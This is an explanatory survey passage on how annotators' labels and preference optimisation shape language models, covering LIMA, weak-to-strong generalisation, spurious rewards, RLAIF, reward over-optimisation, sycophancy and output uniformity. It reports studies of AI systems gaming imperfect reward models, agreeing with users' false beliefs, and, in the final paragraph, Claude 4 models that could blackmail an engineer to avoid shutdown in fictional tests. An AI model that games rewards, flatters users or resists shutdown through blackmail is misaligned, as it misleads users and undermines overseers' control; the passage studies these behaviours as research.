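With *n* random numbers, the average gap between neighbours is about 1/*n*, and the labels show only which gap contains the threshold. A learner that chooses its own questions can start with 0.5. A "yes" means the threshold is no higher than 0.5, so the learner asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the remaining range. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an exponential speedup over random examples. A teacher who knows the threshold can present 0.2995 labelled "no" and 0.3005 labelled "yes". *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) explains that a teacher can guide the learner to the boundary, which a learner that asks questions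 still has to explore.

Locating the threshold to within a thousandth takes about 10 bits. When the learner chooses the questions, each answer supplies one bit. Labels for a thousand random points supply roughly the same total as the learner's questions, because the learner could have predicted nearly all of those labels from the others. The teacher's two labels supply at most two bits, and the rest of the information comes from the choice of 0.2995 and 0.3005.

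An annotator who labels whatever appears on the screen contributes nothing of this second kind. Zhu and colleagues call this annotator a "label oracle" and expect a human teacher who can select or write the best examples to do far better. InstructGPT's contractors both labelled examples they were given and wrote their own. They wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration training data, but only 20% of those in the ranking training data. Customers wrote the other prompts, and language models wrote the outputs that the contractors ranked.

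In the backflip experiment, the program chose to ask people about the pairs of clips for which its predictions of their preference were least certain. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that a program that chooses its questions can keep the number of human judgements from growing with the amount of practice. Their program keeps track of every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. When the agent does something new, the program checks whether those functions give roughly the same reward. If they do, it uses that value; otherwise, it asks people to compare the new behaviour with a fixed reference. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward might be and how precisely the program needs to know it.

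The proof requires annotators to be somewhat inconsistent. If they always chose the better of two outcomes, their choices would reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. An agent can't tell from this whether to choose a certain B or an equal chance of A or C. If people choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C only 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A far above the other two, and the gamble is clearly better. Wang and colleagues show that no algorithm can always identify the best policy unless people's choices vary in this way and the formula behind them is known.

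A teacher who wants to choose the best examples also has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues compare training data to a coded message that the learning algorithm decodes, so the right message depends on the algorithm. In the tree example, suppose the correct value of *w* is 3, so a tree with a 50-centimetre trunk is 150 years old. If the algorithm only minimises the squared error, that one tree with its true age is enough to teach the correct value. If an engineer has added a penalty of 500*w*² to discourage large parameters, the same label gives a *w* of only 2.5. To teach the value 3 with this tree, the annotator would have to record its age as 180 years. An annotator who counts the rings correctly and doesn't know about the penalty would have no reason to do that.

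## What models learn without human labels

Most of a language model's training uses text that nobody labelled, so much of what the model can do may not come from annotators. Researchers have tried to find out how much does by giving models very few human labels, faulty labels or none.

### What a base model can already do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of demonstrations should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange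 and wikiHow and 50 from an existing dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. In 65% of cases, they found LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

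These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so people still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA needed no paid comparisons, but its demonstrations contained more human judgement than you would expect from their number, because forum users had already rated many of them. For Stack Exchange, the researchers took the top answer to each question, required a score of at least 10 from the site's users, and removed answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

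*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggests that even fine-tuning may be unnecessary, because a base model can perform well as an assistant if the prompt contains suitable examples. But people may like an answer for its style, so critics of the hypothesis turned to tasks in which style matters less. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested base models after adapting only the final layer, which converts a model's internal calculations into token scores. This was enough to make the answers safe and non-toxic, but the models still did clearly worse than fully trained ones on mathematics problems and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

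The two sides disagreed partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the complexity of a task by the length of the shortest program that performs it well enough. For a task *T*, a required score δ and a model with parameters θ, the complexity is

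$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

where *P*<sub>θ</sub> is a program *P* that can use the model. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would have to be very long, because it would need to understand the language as well as do the sums. With a pretrained model available, the program might need only a short prompt, a few compressed training examples or some extra parameters. In these terms, the hypothesis is that pretraining makes many complex tasks simple.

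The results support the hypothesis for good performance but not always for the best performance. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. For a model with 3 billion parameters, however, scores kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had made the ability much easier to use, although it had also included training data for the same test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to changes in the final layer. In their tests, such changes produced neither short programs nor high scores.

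In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) controlled only the first two tokens of a base model's answers. Olmo-3-7B normally solved 42% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. When the researchers made every answer begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75%. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, so one thing the training changed was how the model began its answers.

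The word "Okay" had this effect because of the training data. The last part of Olmo's pretraining, called mid-training, used selected material that included machine-generated examples of reasoning, and 83% of those examples began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and trained the model again. Its accuracy on answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

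This complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis. The base model could already reason, but it had apparently learned to do so partly from demonstrations that no annotator wrote. When developers include worked solutions in pretraining data, an ability the model has before post-training may not have come from ordinary text.

### Learning from a weaker labeller

If a base model already has most of an ability, labels may only need to indicate which ability the developer wants, and some of them can be wrong. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker model's faulty labels and then outperforms that model. Burns and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024) studied this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used small language models in place of human supervisors.

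*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, from which a large model learns. A second copy of the large model learns from correct labels instead, which shows what the large model could have achieved. The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

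Suppose the small model classifies 60% of film reviews correctly, the large model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the copy trained on correct labels gets 80%. The PGR is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. It would be 0 if the large model had only matched the small one, and negative if it had done worse.

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a loss term that strengthens GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions brought it close to GPT-3.5's performance. The approach worked much less well for reward models. The researchers concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

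To be more accurate than its labeller, a model must sometimes disagree with it. But a weak model's mistakes, unlike the wrong sums in Du and colleagues' experiment, often follow a pattern that a strong model can learn along with the task. Unfamiliar data creates further problems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, and the strong model did worse than its weak labeller on 11 of them.

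How much of the gap a model recovers also depends on the algorithm. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, using labels from a model an eighth of its size. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, searched the strong model's internal representations for a pattern that seemed to mark truth, then gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with it. The weak labels were the same throughout, so the improvement came from how the algorithm used them and what the strong model had already learned.

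The agents could not see the correct labels for their data, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on those labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Random and wrong rewards

A weak model's labels still contain some information about the right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewards without that information in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning with different kinds of reward. The table shows how much its score on MATH-500 rose with each reward.

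| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

The random, wrong-answer and format rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

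Random rewards should not teach a model anything on average, because good and bad answers earn them equally often and the updates cancel out. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a feature of the algorithm that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm stops raising a token at 2% once it reaches 2.4%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops its rise. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% even with spurious rewards.

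Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released test, neither model completed any problems. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers it had already seen, a mechanism that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes.

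Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's abilities. The researchers also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only reversed a drop in the base model's score caused by the standard chat format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise warns that small differences in the prompt can substantially change the baseline for Qwen's mathematics models.

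Leakage can't explain all of the gains, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can also help with newly generated problems. They took two versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from just before mid-training and one from soon after it began, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version 0.6, but in one run the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%. Most runs improved far less, and a developer could identify the lucky one only by checking its answers against the correct ones.

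Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to work in a way that random updates could strengthen by chance.

Even with correct rewards, the effect of training depended on what the model had already learned. Two OLMo versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

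The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of the gains from random rewards as an open question, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards, unless the same training with random rewards raises the score less.

### Replacing the annotators

Other projects replaced human labels with signals that did contain information about the goal, although people still supplied part of that information.

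| System | Human labels removed | Replacement | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Moves by strong players | Search and the results of games against itself | The rules of Go |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Judgements of which answer is less harmful | A language model's criticism and comparisons | Principles, prompts and comparisons for helpfulness |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Demonstrations and comparisons | Automatic checks | Problems, reference answers and tests |

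DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong human players' moves, which served as labels. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters and played only against itself. In each position, a search program used the neural network's estimates to explore continuations, and it usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The optimiser then trained the network to predict the search program's choice and the eventual winner. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

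DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Human moves had been a quick way to learn decent play. AlphaGo Zero could do without them because a program can simulate millions of games of Go and determine each winner exactly, whereas nobody has written comparable rules for judging writing such as a condolence letter.

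For tasks without such rules, developers can ask a language model to judge. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people wrote a short list of principles about harmful behaviour. A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to the principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced human comparisons in training the reward model. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant was less harmful, and less evasive because it explained its objections to a request.

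The reward model still learned from human comparisons of how helpful answers were. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic also did not directly compare AI feedback with human feedback. They made that comparison, using Google's PaLM 2 as the AI labeller and human evaluators to judge the resulting models.

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning only | Human comparisons | AI comparisons |
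|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI comparisons in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. When they combined the two, the results were no better than with human labels alone.

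In these tests, a large model labelled answers for a much smaller one, so the smaller model may have improved only because the labeller was more capable. But AI feedback also helped when the two were the same size. In one experiment, the labeller and the model being trained started as the same model. The labeller graded each new answer from 1 to 10, following instructions the researchers wrote, and people preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time. This fits Swamy and colleagues' idea that judging a text is simpler than writing one.

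AI labelling still depended on earlier human work. PaLM 2 had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers used human comparisons to find the labelling prompts that worked best. The model also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so they asked it about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned from automatic rewards alone after pretraining. A program rewarded it when its final answer matched a reference answer, when its code passed tests and when its output had the required format. Its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked and revised its own reasoning. But that reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes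 mixed languages, which the rewards did not penalize. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company also used demonstrations and rewards based on human preferences.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go starting from random parameters, so reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Researchers disagree about whether it also creates new abilities in language models or only makes those the models learned in pretraining more reliable.

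To test this, researchers often give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised its success rate from 1% to 50% would make the model far more useful, but it could already find the answer without that training.

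*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, sets out the case that reinforcement learning only makes some of a model's existing answers more likely, because the algorithm can only reward answers that the model already produces. With enough attempts, base models often solve as many problems as their trained versions. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, can increase the number of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29.

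The trained model may also differ from the base model at only a few points in a solution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models preferred different next tokens. The mixture solved 18.4% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 10% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. Making the base model start with "Alright" produced only about a third of the trained model's gain, so most of the benefit came from later choices. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. Reinforcement learning improved the trained model's typical answer but apparently reduced the variety of solutions it tried.

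Better evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything the model had been trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. For instance, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". During reinforcement learning, a program rewarded the model only for well-formed answers that ended in the right letter. Many of the problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed.

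After several thousand updates, the model increasingly combined rules into one step, such as turning "bae" into "a", though pretraining had included no combined steps. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model reliably found solutions with 16 attempts. In another test, the existing language model Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits in ways it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

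In the letter experiment, learning from failed answers as well as successful ones helped the model keep improving. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on its own successful answers, it improved faster at first but then stopped. Some successful answers contained invalid steps, and fine-tuning taught the model to repeat these along with the valid ones. Reinforcement learning discouraged steps that were more common in failures than in successes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that negative examples made little difference to how well a model kept its old abilities, but they were not measuring how it acquired new ones.

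*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create abilities by improving the simple skills that make them up. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems makes each step 95% reliable, its success rate on the whole problem rises to 36%. The base model could sometimes do every individual step, but people would almost never have seen it solve the whole problem.

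A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could in principle produce any answer. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but had a clear one by the end. This suggests that training built something new in the model, but it doesn't prove that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

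Training length may explain some of the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. Another 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 40.8%, even when formatting was ignored. The combined steps in the letter experiment also became common only late in training. All of these experiments used automatic rewards, which stay equally accurate however long training continues. Training that long on human feedback is harder because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

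## How optimisation amplifies and alters annotators' preferences

If annotators choose one style of condolence letter over another 55% of the time, a chatbot trained on their comparisons might use that style in 55% of its letters or in nearly all of them, and the comparisons alone do not determine which.

### From a slight preference to a dominant style

Suppose annotators compare warm letters (style A) with formal ones (style B) and choose A 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The exact solution to RLHF's objective multiplies the original probability of each output by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes as an exponential tilt of the original model. The odds of A against B therefore become

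$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the model used both styles equally often before training and β is 0.2, the odds of it using A after training are (55/45)⁵, or 2.73 to 1, so it uses A in 73% of its letters.

| β | Use of A if it was 50% before | Use of A if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

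The annotators' preferences determined the direction of the change, and the developer's choice of β determined its size. A classifier trained on annotators' proportions learns to match them, but the trained model matches them only if β is 1 and the model started with an even split.

A more accurate reward model would not prevent this amplification, because the one in the example already predicts the annotators' choices perfectly. The result is also the same whether every annotator leans slightly towards A or 45% of them always choose B, since the pooled comparisons look the same. In the second case, with β at 0.05, the minority's style almost disappears. Real training often stops before reaching the exact solution, so the shift may be smaller in practice.

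### Reward over-optimisation

Optimisation can also lead a model towards outputs that annotators would not have preferred. A reward model only approximates their judgement, so optimising for high scores will also find outputs that the reward model overrates. In reward over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

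Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against these reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

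The gold score first rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a program picks the one with the highest reward. The gold score then followed the curve

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the smaller reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. At twice that distance, all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

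Simple random errors would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and noise, both following bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, so choosing higher-scoring answers still raises quality. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as growing larger on unfamiliar text.

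Training reward models on more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. At a given distance from the original model, quality was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, with DPO and related methods.

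Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

One model treats training as picking the best of many random candidates. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the average, but comparisons can identify good candidates only among those that annotators have seen. Increasing the number of comparisons, *M*, from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which supports twice as much divergence from the original model but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Beyond that divergence, the comparisons provide no more information about people's preferences for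 optimisation to use.

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' used a large reward model in place of annotators, so neither directly measured how far a trained model departs from what people want.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic.

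Suppose a user states a false belief, and before RLHF the model agrees with probability *p*. Let *g* be the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones. If β is large, so that optimisation is weak, RLHF changes the probability of agreement by about

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,g}{\beta}.$$

The sign of *g* determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before optimisation. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 if the model agreed half the time, but about 0.01 if it agreed 1% of the time. Weak optimisation therefore has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the mistake.

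The strength of optimisation, which the developer sets through β, can determine whether the same comparisons make a model more or less sycophantic. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing, and annotators compare each of them with the same correction. They choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is dangerous and they choose it only 1% of the time. Relative to the correction, the reward is 0.20 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, an average of −0.28. With β at 5, RLHF makes agreement slightly less common. With β at 1, which means stronger optimisation, it makes agreement more common, because the model drops the dangerous answer and uses the other nine more often.

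Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When a program picked the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the others.

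Annotators might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asks the question also judges the answers, as chatbot users do when a company asks them to choose between two replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. Their experiment measured reward models, not annotators, so it can't show how much of the bias came from people. They also show that developers could keep RLHF from increasing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. This would require a reliable way to detect such agreement, but no new comparisons.

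### Typical text and uniform outputs

Preference training can make a model's outputs more alike, although researchers were wrong to blame RLHF for the repetitiveness of text-davinci-002. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged. They attribute much of this uniformity to typicality bias, a human tendency to prefer familiar text.

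To look for this bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness but could differ in their rating for overall helpfulness. Annotators tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answers that a base model found more probable. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as true quality plus α log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*), where α is the strength of the bias. If several outputs are equally good, the optimal policy becomes

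$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. If the developer then halves β, the probability of the most common joke rises to 92%. Annotators would need only a slight preference for the familiar joke to produce this result.

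The evidence for typicality bias has a weakness, because the answers in each pair matched in correctness but might have differed in clarity or completeness. Annotators may therefore have had good reasons to prefer the more typical one. The bias also can't explain all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed at successive stages in the training of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss occurred before the model learned from any comparisons.

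Other researchers place the cause elsewhere:

- *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem to training on instructions. When the researchers asked models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of the responses were the same.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising average reward, which a model can achieve by always giving one high-scoring output. The KL penalty only counteracts this pressure.
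- *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can concentrate a model on a few valid outputs when the model can't represent the ideal, more varied policy.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can correct outputs that are too uniform as well as ones that are too varied, and that its effect depends on the model and the data. The paper also notes that collecting more preference data would not remove typicality bias, because a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

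The trained model can still produce much of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several poems along with their probabilities, the Tülu model's diversity score after DPO was about 30%, almost three times its score when they asked for one poem at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary, however, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers at once worked about as well.

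### Overused words

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether annotators' preferences were responsible. They gave the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and one that had been through post-training, including DPO, and had each write the rest. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the post-trained model 51.4 times. For "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had in the original second halves.

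Juzek and Ward then created 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the overused words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators, and excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

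In principle, even a 52.4% preference for one style could have a large effect. It implies a reward gap of about 0.096, and with β at 0.02 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favoured style by about 120. But the evidence for the preference itself is weak. The test that Juzek and Ward relied on treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also ran an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, but the reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

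The results for individual words are also mixed. "Nuanced" had increased in use more than any other word, but participants chose the abstracts containing it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to readers. For this reason, they had removed abstracts with "delve" and 20 other notorious words, so the experiment did not test "delve", the best-known example.

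Even if annotators do prefer these words, their reasons are unclear. They might be skimming unfamiliar text and treating certain words as signs of quality. Many annotators are young and may favour words that are becoming more common, as most of the overused words already were before chatbots appeared. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the annotators' own dialects of English, but follow-up research has not confirmed this.

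Preference training may also affect grammar. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, asked models to continue phrases such as "The dogs who ate the cake" with "is" or "are". An early GPT-3 base model had difficulty with different sentences than people did, while the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 made more human-like mistakes. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 in other ways, so the comparison does not show that annotators' rankings caused the difference.

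### Values from the base model

Developers build a reward model from a language model that already has tendencies. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built from Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built from Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

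The difference extended to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Those built from Llama gave higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "family" and "friends". When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities the Llama and Gemma base models gave these words, before any annotator had compared their outputs.

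To test how long such differences last, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from each family, on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different dataset of about 100,000 comparisons, the gap largely disappeared. But reward models built from a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

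One-word answers to grand questions are unlike most of the text that annotators compare, so the comparisons may contain little information about how to rank such answers. Something other than the labels then determines the result, as it does when networks that fit the same photograph labels disagree about new images. In RLHF, a base model can influence the final chatbot because it provides the starting point for the policy and its tendencies affect the scores used to train that policy.

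### Narrow and broad effects of examples

A model may apply what it learns from examples only to similar situations, or to very different ones as well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after the company's Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional tests. In some of these tests, a model working as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

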